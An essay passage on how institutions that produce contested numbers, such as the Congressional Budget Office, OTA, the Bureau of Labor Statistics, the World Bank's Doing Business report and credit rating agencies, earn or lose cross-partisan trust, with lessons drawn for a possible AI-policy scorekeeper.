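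Coin tosses don't involve party loyalty, so in a separate telephone survey, interviewers asked 1,464 people about spending on prisons. They told some respondents that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk-show host, supported or opposed it, and told others the same about Phil Donahue, a liberal one. The host's opinion had the most influence on respondents who thought he knew a lot about the subject and usually agreed with them. These two beliefs explained his influence better than ideology alone did.

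On many questions in AI policy, what helps one camp hurts the other, so no scorekeeper can share the interests of both. Trust across camps then has to come mostly from checks and penalties, which an institution can build in even if nobody believes its staff mean well.

### Accurate, neutral and legitimate

Checks mainly protect accuracy, which is only part of what an institution needs. Cash and colleagues (2003) argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that scientific information influences decisions when it is credible, salient and legitimate. It is credible when the evidence and reasoning look sound, salient when it answers a question decision-makers have, in time for them to use it, and legitimate when the people affected regard the process as fair to their interests and views. The argument drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*.

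Even a perfect count of the chips in China would have little relevance to an argument about Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia.

People often confuse a body's independence with its accuracy, neutrality or legitimacy. A body is accurate if its figures are close to the truth, neutral if it doesn't lean towards one side, and legitimate if those affected accept its right to produce the figures and the way it produced them. An institution can have some of these qualities without the others.

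CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and American models could be right and still look partisan, because the unit answers to the commerce secretary. Individual scientists can also look partisan when they take part in a contested debate. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that when scientists speak about such risks, people see their politics and credibility differently. More accurate tests would do little for CAISI's reputation among people who suspect its motives, but changing who it reports to might do more.

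A balanced panel can be wrong. Suppose Congress appointed equal numbers of supporters and critics of the chip controls to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China. If one half insisted on the former officials' figure of 25,000 and the other half on Epoch AI's 660,000, they might compromise on about 340,000, a number that neither source supports. Each half would also have a reason to start with a more extreme figure next time to pull the midpoint its way. Even a panel with no political lean could make the same mistake as everybody else if all its members relied on the same few smuggling cases.

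A finding can lack legitimacy even when it is accurate and its source has no stake in it. Suppose the National Security Agency was right about the Fable 5 jailbreak and had no preference about what happened to Anthropic. The public still could not see the agency's evidence or question it. A company that has just lost a product has good reason to object to that.

Efforts to make a body more legitimate can reduce its accuracy. Giving every interested party a seat makes the process fairer, but it also brings in people who want a particular answer and slows the work down. Trust also may not transfer between subjects. Besley and colleagues found in *There is not one public* that the link between seeing scientists as competent and supporting their research varied across genetic modification, nuclear energy, climate change and self-driving cars. An AI scorekeeper trusted for its tests of models'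 hacking ability might have to earn trust again when it started counting chips.

### Seven things to look for

These arguments suggest seven features that would give both sides reason to believe a scorekeeper, including one they suspect of bias.

| Feature | What it prevents | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Methods fixed in advance | Choosing the method that gives the preferred answer | A dated method, public before the data came in |
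| Work that others can repeat | Errors and slants that outsiders can't see | Open data and code, or an outside team that has rerun the work |
| Money that no party controls | Budget cuts as punishment for a finding | Funding for several years, or from several sources with opposing interests |
| Leaders whom neither side can remove alone | Dismissal after bad news | Fixed terms, and removal only with support from both sides |
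| A duty to publish | Burying unwelcome results | A deadline that applies whatever the result |
| Access by right | Companies or agencies choosing what to show | Legal power to inspect models, records or sites |
| A public record of errors | A steady slant that nobody notices | Past estimates listed beside later outcomes |

Fixing methods in advance is a practical way to make the commitment that lets a biased adviser tell the truth. In Lupia and McCubbins's formula, repeatable work raises the chance of being checked, but only if somebody repeats it.

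The rules on money and leaders deal with the scorekeeper's incentives. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) shows in a formal model that the information a strongly biased policymaker receives will come to be biased in the same direction. This can happen without anyone lying, because people who produce information for the policymaker can learn what is welcome. A scorekeeper that answers to several parties with different biases has less reason to please any one of them.

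A duty to publish matters because a body can mislead people without publishing a false number. Suppose it ran ten evaluations, of which five showed a gap of four months and five a gap of eight, and released only the five that showed eight. Readers would conclude that the gap was eight months, when the average across all ten was six.

A record of errors also helps readers choose better sources. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes experiments by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) in which people never learned whether the advice they got was right. They gave more weight to advisers who tended to agree with them than to equally accurate advisers who agreed less often. People who get no feedback may well treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. But a record works only for estimates that can later be checked. Nobody may ever learn exactly how many chips smugglers moved in 2024, so a scorekeeper would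 also need to publish forecasts of figures that will become known, such as a company's next reported sales.

Some of these features conflict. If a scorekeeper publishes a held-out benchmark so that others can repeat its tests, developers can train on the questions. It could instead keep the questions private, let an outside auditor run the tests, and release old questions when it replaces them. A right of access to records can involve trade secrets and classified material, which limit what the scorekeeper can publish. Methods fixed in advance also go out of date, so a scorekeeper needs scheduled revisions.

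The importance of each feature also depends on the question. Access by right adds little when testers can download an open-weight model, but it is probably the most important feature for counting chips, because companies and governments hold the sales records. A duty to publish would have helped most in the Fable dispute, where the government had evidence it didn't release.

### People who reject every source

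Perhaps none of this matters if partisans believe whatever suits them. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge new information by whether it supports what they want to think. In a well-known experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Researchers have since had trouble reproducing that backfire, but people commonly dismiss evidence from the other side.

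Some of this behaviour is sensible. Negative news about a candidate sometimes strengthens a voter's support, and Cohen and colleagues showed that this can happen in a model where voters reason perfectly well, as long as they suspect that the source is biased and know that it wants the opposite of what they want. In the chip controls example, both camps were also right, by their own standards, to ignore a neutral verdict. Both cases could look like stubbornness to an outsider.

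A better source should persuade partisans who reject a fact because they distrust whoever stated it, but who states a fact and how it was checked should matter little to those who don't want it to be true. Berinsky found that changing the speaker changed minds in both parties, and Lupia and McCubbins found that checks and penalties made people follow advisers they would otherwise have ignored. Paying people for accuracy also shrank partisan gaps in earlier experiments. These results show that some people will listen, though the effects were modest and, in Berinsky's case, brief.

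Some people will believe that a scorekeeper is a front for China or for the AI companies, and they will probably think the same of whoever audits it. They would put the chance of an honest check close to zero, so the formula gives them no reason to trust the result.

A scorekeeper doesn't have to persuade most voters directly. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing car insurance initiatives. Lupia found that badly informed voters who knew which groups had endorsed which initiative could vote much like well-informed voters. Most people will never read a report on model evaluations, but will hear about it from a politician, union or commentator they already follow. The scorekeeper's main audience is therefore the few hundred staff members, journalists and lobbyists who advise these sources. They have stronger partisan incentives than the public, but they deal with each other repeatedly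 and can lose credibility by citing a number that the other side can easily show to be wrong.

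## How the Congressional Budget Office gets its scores accepted

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has estimated the cost of legislation since 1975. Staff members, journalists and lobbyists use its estimates, called scores, when they argue about the US federal budget, and both parties quote them. CBO is the best-known evidence for the idea that opposing sides can come to trust one source. But politicians often use its scores because the rules of Congress require a number, and using them for that reason takes much less trust.

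### An office that belongs to Congress

In the early 1970s, Congress depended on the White House for most of its budget figures. President Nixon was also refusing to spend money that Congress had approved, a practice called impoundment. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricted impoundment, gave each chamber a Budget Committee, and created CBO to supply those committees with their own figures.

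According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office*, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, jointly appoint the office's director. The law requires them to ignore political affiliation. In practice, the two Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate, and the leaders accept the recommendation. The term lasts four years, with no limit on reappointment.

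Either chamber of Congress can remove the director by passing a resolution. This gives the director little formal protection, because a majority in one chamber could dismiss a director for an unwelcome score. Neither chamber has ever used the power.

CBO makes no policy recommendations, a practice that goes back to its first director, Alice Rivlin. One of its regular reports, *Options for Reducing the Deficit*, lists ways to save money without endorsing any, so readers who disagree about what the government should spend can all use it.

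The 1974 law also lets the director request information from federal agencies. For sensitive data, analysts still have to negotiate agreements that specify who may see it and for how long. In September 2024, Congress strengthened this access with a data-sharing law that also requires CBO to protect the data as strictly as the supplying agency does. An AI scorekeeper would need similar terms to see chip companies' sales records.

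### How analysts score a bill

CBO starts from a baseline, its ten-year projection of federal spending and revenue if existing laws mostly stay in place. A bill's score is CBO's estimate of how the bill would change that projection. For tax changes, CBO has to use estimates from another office of Congress, the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation.

One provision of the 2025 tax law stops several groups of immigrants from claiming tax credits for health insurance. *Answers to Questions for the Record* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026), a set of replies to members of the House, describes how CBO scored this provision. Analysts counted the people in those groups from immigration and State Department records and adjusted the count to match CBO's population projections. They then estimated how many would have met the credit's other conditions, including its income limits, and how many of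 those would have bought insurance. For this last step they assumed that recent immigrants use federal programmes less than similar people born in the United States.

The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the provision would reduce enrolment over ten years by an average of 800,000 people a year in the subsidised insurance marketplaces and 200,000 in a related programme for people on low incomes. That is 10 million person-years of coverage. It estimated savings of $69.8 billion, or about $7,000 for each person-year. Someone who doubts the total can point to the step they think is wrong.

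Some steps are conventions for treating different bills consistently. When an administration has formally proposed a rule but not adopted it, CBO typically builds half of the rule's estimated effect into the baseline. The rule will either take effect or not, so half is almost certain to be wrong in any single case, but it is a reasonable average when the outcome is unknown.

### Rules that need a number

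Congress limits how much some bills may add to the deficit, and somebody has to determine whether a bill is within the limit. This matters most in reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. In 2025, the Senate Finance Committee's part of the tax bill could add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years and, under a separate rule, nothing after that. Senators who think an estimate is wrong still have to deal with it, because a bill that breaks these limits can become subject to the 60-vote requirement.

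CBO's scores therefore settle disputes because of a rule that CBO doesn't control. Under the 1974 law, the Budget Committees decide which estimates count for enforcement, although they normally use CBO's. They also control some of the scoring conventions. For example, CBO's cost estimates usually leave out the interest on any extra debt, and CBO would include it in the scores used for enforcement only if the committees told it to.

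A separate law, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, orders automatic spending cuts if new laws add to deficits. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) makes the official estimate and keeps the tally, generally using its own figures. Congress can require OMB to use the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) figures but rarely has. When CBO (2025) calculated what cuts the 2025 tax law might trigger, OMB had not yet entered the law in its tally. Congress can also cancel the balance before any cuts happen.

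### One tax law, two scores

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on July 4, 2025, extended many tax cuts from 2017 that were about to expire. Whether that costs anything depends on what would have happened otherwise. CBO's usual baseline follows current law, under which the tax cuts would have ended. The Senate's budget resolution let Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, adjust the baseline to reflect "current policy", which assumed that the tax cuts would continue. CBO scored the legislation both ways.

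| Legislation | Change in deficits over 2025–2034 against current law | Change against the Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tax title of the Senate's draft | Up nearly $3.5 trillion | Down $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate draft, late June | Up nearly $3.3 trillion | Down $0.5 trillion |
| Law as enacted | Up $3.4 trillion | Down $0.4 trillion |

The figures for the tax title come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the committee. The office's *Cost Estimate* (2025) for the whole draft used the Senate's baseline, and Fortune (2025) reported the current-law score beside it. The current-law figure for the final act is in the office's *Cost Estimate* (2025) of July 21. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans' Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) gave scores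 on both baselines.

The two scores of the enacted law differ by about $3.8 trillion. Nearly all of the difference is the estimated cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 act, which the Senate's baseline already included.

Merkley asked whether the tax title would increase deficits by more than $1.5 trillion, and whether it would increase them after 2034. CBO answered yes to both, but explained in footnotes that both answers were no when measured against the Senate's baseline. The Senate used its own baseline, so the bill went ahead.

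Both scores were correct, and they implied the same future deficits and debt. The government will collect the same taxes under the law whichever baseline people prefer. According to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, CBO projected that federal debt would reach 127% of annual output by 2034. The two sides could have agreed on that figure and still disagreed about how much of the debt to blame on the new law.

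The best argument against the current-policy baseline is that it can hide the cost of a tax cut. Suppose Congress passes a cut worth $100 billion a year that expires after five years, which scores $500 billion, and then extends it for another ten. The extension scores $1 trillion against current law but nothing against current policy, so Congress has cut taxes by $1.5 trillion at a recorded cost of $500 billion. *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, published by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, called current law the more appropriate baseline. The $3.9 trillion in its title includes interest, which the official score left out.

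CBO's usual baseline doesn't strictly follow current law either. A 1985 statute requires CBO to assume that most large spending programmes will continue after they expire, and that Social Security will pay full benefits even after its trust fund runs out. In January 2025, CBO estimated that extending the programmes added $1.8 trillion to projected deficits over ten years, and that fully funding benefits and highways added $1.7 trillion. The net effect of these rules was $3.1 trillion, because CBO must also assume that expiring excise taxes will continue, which reduced projected deficits by $0.4 trillion. Someone who wants to extend tax cuts can reasonably ask why CBO assumes that food aid will continue but lower income tax rates will not.

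More data would not resolve that argument, because it is about what to compare the law with. CBO could publish both scores, but it could not make senators use the one that was less convenient for the majority. More data would also not settle a dispute about the gap between American and Chinese AI models if people disagreed about whether to count unreleased ones.

Republicans still asked CBO for the second score instead of taking a friendlier estimate from somewhere else. That is some evidence that CBO's numbers matter even to people who want to avoid one of them. Democrats cited CBO's current-law score, so the two parties used the same source but disagreed about what the law cost.

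### How accurate the scores are

CBO regularly reviews the accuracy of its past projections of revenue, spending, deficits and debt, and it has published the data and code so that anyone can repeat the reviews. It also compares its economic forecasts with those of the White House and private forecasters. Over several decades, all three have typically made errors of about the same size, partly because they all tend to miss recessions. The comparison isn't exact, because White House forecasts assume that Congress will adopt the president's policies.

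CBO's advantage over the White House is that it has less to gain from a particular answer, so readers have less reason to correct its forecasts for bias. Its reputation can't depend on forecasting much better than the White House.

CBO's best-known miss concerned the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform. In March 2010 CBO projected that 21 million people would have insurance through the law's new marketplaces in 2016. The actual number was about 10 million, partly because fewer employers than expected dropped their own health plans. During President Trump's first term Republicans attacked CBO for its scores of their attempts to repeal the law, according to The Hill's *House Budget Committee 'not considering' firing CBO director*, and the enrolment miss gave them a concrete error to cite.

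It is often hard to show that a score was wrong. In 2022 CBO estimated that extra money for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to enforce tax law would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of September 2024. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Republican, pointed out that the Biden administration had reported only $1.3 billion. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered specific campaigns against wealthy taxpayers, and that the IRS had not tracked everything it collected with the new money. CBO had already lowered its projections in February 2024, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors.

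Both could be partly right. The original estimate was probably too high, since CBO later cut it, but nobody can calculate how much too high it was. A scorekeeper's right to see an agency's records is little help if the agency never collected them.

Congress also took back some of the money after CBO had scored the policy. A score estimates the difference a bill would make if agencies carried it out as expected, but the effects of later laws, court rulings and economic changes often mix with the bill's. CBO's overall deficit projections are therefore easier to check than its scores.

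### What the critics ask for

Eight Republican members of the House sent CBO written questions after a hearing in November 2025. Several wanted it to publish the models behind its work so that outsiders could replicate the results. Representative Lloyd Smucker noted that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had built its own tax model using code that CBO released for one of its models.

CBO agreed in principle and listed some models it had posted, but said it could not publish them all. Some models rely on confidential tax or health data, and an outsider could work out the confidential inputs by combining such a model with the published projections. Preparing code for outsiders also takes time from an office of about 270 people, which receives more requests than it can answer.

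Outside auditors with legal access to CBO's data could rerun its models without publishing them. CBO told members of Congress that they could help by making data such as tax records available to independent researchers and by paying for the work of publishing more code. This seems a fair answer, though an office that controls its own workload will tend to put other work ahead of helping its critics.

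CBO has agreed to smaller requests that did not require it to change an estimate. It promised to post detailed reports on spending bills soon after they became law and to publish a model of how tariffs affect the budget. It also agreed to include in its February 2026 outlook a chart showing what would happen to Social Security benefits if the trust fund ran out.

Another long-running demand is for "dynamic" scoring, which counts how a bill would change the size of the economy and how that change would affect the budget. Supporters of tax cuts often argue that ordinary scores overstate the cost of the cuts by ignoring the growth they would produce. House rules already require a dynamic estimate for major bills where practicable.

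The House's version of the 2025 tax bill would have increased deficits by $2.4 trillion before interest, by the ordinary estimate. According to a summary posted by the Dreier Roundtable, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the tax committee's staff found that economic effects, including growth, would reduce this by only $85 billion, or about 3.5%. CBO's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) projects that the enacted law will also raise interest rates, which makes government debt more expensive.

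That paper also shows how many assumptions a dynamic score needs. CBO assumes that households that cannot borrow or save will spend all of an extra dollar this year, while those that can will spend two cents of each extra dollar of lifetime income. It then estimates how the first round of spending affects output. In the central estimate, an extra $100 billion of demand would raise output by $115 billion over a year, but the range is $38 billion to $190 billion. Over two years the central estimate falls to $50 billion, because output later drops below where it would have been. Dynamic scores include effects that matter, but they also give opponents more assumptions to attack.

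Another objection is that even an accurate score can distort the debate because it covers so little. An ordinary score counts the federal government's costs over ten years. A gene therapy that is expensive now and prevents decades of illness can look like a bad buy, because many of the savings come later or go to people outside the federal government. CBO says it can estimate effects beyond ten years if Congress asks, and alongside its score of the 2025 law it published an estimate that 10 million more people would be uninsured in 2034. But the budget limits apply to the deficit figure, so that figure tends to get the attention.

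The rules also encourage legislators to write bills to suit the score. CBO often gives drafters confidential preliminary estimates, so they can revise a bill before anyone else sees it. They can make a tax cut temporary to keep its ten-year cost down and leave a later Congress to extend it. The American Action Forum reported that CBO put the cost of the 2025 law at $4.1 trillion with interest, and at $5 trillion if Congress made certain temporary provisions permanent. If an AI scorekeeper's benchmark decided who could sell a model, developers would have the same incentive to aim for it.

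### The office's standing in 2026

CBO's scores were still in routine use this year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion* used CBO's estimate of a bill that mainly funds immigration enforcement. At a Senate hearing in April, a senator asked CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, about security after a 2025 cyberattack on the office, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). Swagel had asked the House for $76.3 million for 2027, a 2% increase, in his *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*.

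Swagel is a former Treasury official under President George W. Bush, yet his office estimated that a Republican president's main law would cost $3.4 trillion. When Swagel was reappointed in 2023, Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse called him "a fair arbiter when scoring bills", according to the House Budget Committee (2023).

Swagel's term ends on January 3, 2027, just as Democrats take control of both chambers and therefore of the appointment. The congressional leaders do not appear to have named a successor, and Swagel can stay until they do. Acting directors once ran the office for nearly two years, after Rudolph Penner left in 1987.

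The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has had a harder time. House members tried to cut its funding nearly in half in 2025. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director at the White House budget office, to run it for 15 years (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). The president nominates the head of GAO but has no formal role in choosing CBO's director.

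GAO has ruled that the administration repeatedly broke the law by withholding money, and its head can sue to have the money released. CBO cannot sue, so a president has less to gain by controlling it. Congress can still close its own expert offices, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

### Fiscal councils in other countries

The record of one American office can't show whether independent scorekeepers generally make budgets more honest. Many other countries have set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that make or check official forecasts, and their experience allows a broader comparison.

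Governments have an incentive to forecast strong growth, because it makes tax cuts and spending look affordable. In 2011, the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, forecasts made one year ahead overstated budget balances by 0.2% of national output, those made two years ahead by 0.8%, and those made three years ahead by 1.5%.

Beetsma and colleagues (2019) used an International Monetary Fund database that listed nearly 40 councils at the end of 2016. They reported tentative evidence that countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and to comply better with their own budget rules.

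The main difficulty is reverse causation, since honest budgeting may lead to councils and not the other way round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful governments overestimate their budget balance by 0.2% of output and careless ones by 1%. If only the careful governments set up councils, forecasts in countries with councils will be better by 0.8 percentage points, even if the councils do nothing.

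Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, but countries often create councils after a debt crisis, when finance ministries are becoming more cautious anyway. The European Union provides a slightly better test. In 2013 it required euro countries to base their budgets on forecasts that an independent body had produced or endorsed, so some governments created a council, or gave an existing one new duties, without having wanted to. But the EU tightened its own supervision of national budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change made the forecasts more careful.

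## How scorekeepers have failed

The Congressional Budget Office has annoyed both parties for fifty years and still publishes its scores, which is some evidence that a trusted source can survive political pressure. Other scorekeepers have done much worse. Politicians have closed one, fired the head of another, pressed the staff of a third to change its data, and prosecuted a statistician whose figures were right. Credit rating agencies took money from the companies whose products they graded.

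### Closing the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, two years before CBO and for much the same reason. Members were tired of depending on the executive branch's experts. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects such as energy, health care and weapons.

The design of the Office of Technology Assessment looked fair. Its board, which hired the director, had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The law required executive agencies to supply any information the office asked for. The office stopped making recommendations after its first assessment, according to former assistant director Peter Blair in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*.

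Critics' main complaints, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, were that the office duplicated other agencies' work, that its reports could take 18 months or more and often arrived after Congress had decided, and that it favoured Democrats. The charge of bias came mostly from the office's work on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 paper for the office, Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, was very sceptical that the shield could work. The Heritage Foundation accused staff of trying to discredit the plan. The office's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they endorsed it, but Heritage said they were also unsympathetic to missile defence.

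The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, so the scepticism looks reasonable now. But that scepticism did the office little good, because supporters of one party's favourite project find it hard to tell accurate bad news about it from bias.

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government. The Office of Technology Assessment depended on Congress for its yearly funding, then about $22 million. Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, praised the office's staff as "good, solid professionals" but said other agencies could do the work. The House voted to move the office's functions into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that this would harm the research service, and in the end Congress paid only for an orderly closure. The office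 shut in September 1995.

The much larger GAO, Congress's auditor, survived the cuts that closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), though it lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998. *The Death of an Agency* (Bimber 1998) argues that outright closures are rare in Washington because most agencies have somebody to defend them. Congress picked OTA for its tiny budget, low visibility and lack of a constituency. Blair similarly argues that OTA accounted for perhaps 1% of the legislative budget, so cutting it let Republicans say they had eliminated a whole agency.

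Neutrality may have contributed to the office's closure. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) says the office had few enemies because it avoided taking sides, but that this also left nobody eager to fight for it. The essay suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. I doubt this would have worked in 1995, since the party most likely to support it had just lost both chambers of Congress.

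Blair's explanation seems better to me. The office mostly served committee chairs, and in 1995 the chairs changed. About a third of the members were new, and many of them didn't know what the office was.

Of the seven features that give opposing sides reason to believe a scorekeeper, the office most obviously lacked funding that no party controls. Multi-year funding might have helped it survive the first round of cuts, though the same majority could have cancelled that too. The office would have been safer doing work that Congress needed. The Senate needed budget estimates to use reconciliation, but members could vote without a technology assessment.

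Closing the office left a gap that Congress has only partly filled. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and its technology team has since grown to more than 100 people. Germany kept its equivalent office, which produced a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress never repealed the American office's statute, so it could revive the office just by funding it.

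### Firing the labour statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that American employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later, President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said the numbers were rigged.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its figures every month. It surveys employers, publishes an estimate based on the early replies, and corrects it as late replies come in. The commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025).

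Trump also accused McEntarfer of faking job growth to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, and cited a correction of 818,000 jobs as proof. But the bureau announced that correction in August 2024, more than two months before the vote, and someone trying to help Harris would have waited until after it.

The president did not need to prove any of this to fire McEntarfer. Under the 1884 law that created the post, the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed", and Government Executive (2025) noted that the law sets no conditions for removal. Her support in the Senate did not protect her either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* pointed out that 86 senators had voted to confirm her, including JD Vance, now the vice-president.

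Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report for a time. The White House withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015, in a batch of nominees approved 51 to 47. That same morning the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026).

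Nobody has found evidence that anyone manipulated the figures before or after the firing. The bureau has since reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation, neither of which suited the White House. Replacing the person at the top does not change the numbers, mainly because career staff calculate them by published methods. That safeguard could weaken, because the administration is stripping about 50,000 federal employees of job protections. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that the change will reach the statisticians.

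The quality of the data has suffered more from a shortage of money and staff. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that the bureau's funding fell by more than 22% after inflation between 2010 and 2025, under presidents of both parties. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, it could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, which had never happened before.

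*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the firing cost about $20 billion in lost output, compared with the bureau's whole budget of $704 million. The paper measures the rise in an index of economic policy uncertainty, which counts newspaper articles on the subject, from the week before the firing to the week after. It then uses earlier research to convert that rise into lost output.

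I would not rely on the $20 billion figure. Trump had announced new tariffs the night before, and the jobs report was itself alarming, so it is hard to separate the effect of the firing from the effects of that week's other news. Groshen, one of the economists, also used to run the bureau.

This scorekeeper lacked a leader whom neither side could remove alone. Congress could have let the president remove the commissioner only for a good reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* counts such limits at 16 of 33 federal boards and commissions. Later that August, however, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor who has this protection, by claiming he had cause. She disputed the claim, and the two sides went to court. A similar rule would probably have turned McEntarfer's dismissal into a long lawsuit, which would have been an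 improvement because a president may hesitate to start a fight that lasts months and requires evidence.

Publicity protected the bureau better than the law did. The American Statistical Association found coverage in at least 86 news outlets within four days, and thought it had probably helped to stop Antoni's confirmation. Other statistics chiefs have lost their posts with little coverage. In 2005 the Justice Department removed the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics, who had refused to alter a summary of a survey on traffic stops. The association found about eight articles on that case, about half a dozen on the forced reassignment in 2018 of the head of the Economic Research Service, an Agriculture Department statistical agency, and 11 on the removal of the education statistics commissioner in February 2025. A new AI scorekeeper would probably get as little attention as these smaller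 agencies, at least until investors came to depend on its numbers.

### Changing China's rank

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report on how easy each country's rules made it to start and run a company. The Bank soon added a ranking, which eventually covered 190 economies. Governments took the ranking seriously. India set out to reach the top 50 and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

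In 2017 a draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* report had China falling from 78th to 85th. The Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and China, a large shareholder, was unhappy about its rank. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021) that aides to the Bank's president, and later its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, pressed the team to find a way to improve China's position. The team considered adding Hong Kong's data but instead changed China's scores for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China stayed at 78th.

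Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her. The Fund's board kept her in the job, saying that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly. The World Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021, after also finding problems with the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

The changes raised China's score by only about one point out of 100, but that was worth seven places because countries in the middle of the table had very similar scores. Nobody had to invent a number, because scoring a country's laws involves many judgements, and a manager who wants a particular result can ask staff to look again at the ones that came out badly. An estimate of how many months Chinese AI models trail American ones also combines many small choices into a single figure that governments care about.

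*Doing Business* had a public scoring method, but fixing the method in advance was not enough. Outsiders could not see the judgements behind each score, so they could not repeat the work. The managers also answered to the governments they ranked.

I think a better design would have helped more here than in the other four cases, because the changes depended on secrecy. If the Bank had kept a public log of every change made after the first draft, with the reason for it, the team could have refused the request by pointing out that everyone would see the change. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, came out in 2024 with more of the underlying data and no overall ranking. Dropping the ranking removes what governments were lobbying for, but it also makes the report less useful for quick comparisons.

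### Letting banks choose their rater

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with triple-A as the top grade. The seller of a bond usually pays for its rating. In the 2000s banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them.

The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's, the credit rating agency, gave a triple-A grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Only six private American companies had that grade in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate subcommittee, also in 2011, found that 93% of that year's triple-A securities backed by subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, had been downgraded to "junk".

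A bank could ask several agencies for a provisional view and hire the one it liked best. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose that 75% of a security really deserves a triple-A grade, and that three agencies each estimate the share independently, with errors that average zero and a standard deviation of four points. The highest of three such estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high:

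75 + 0.85 × 4 ≈ 78.4%

The bank hires the agency with the highest estimate, so investors typically see a figure more than three points too high. The other two agencies lose the fee, which gives them a reason to be less strict next time. Moody's revenue from rating such products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

Moody's began charging the sellers of bonds for ratings in 1970, while S&P went on charging investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher grades while only Moody's charged sellers. When S&P began charging sellers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

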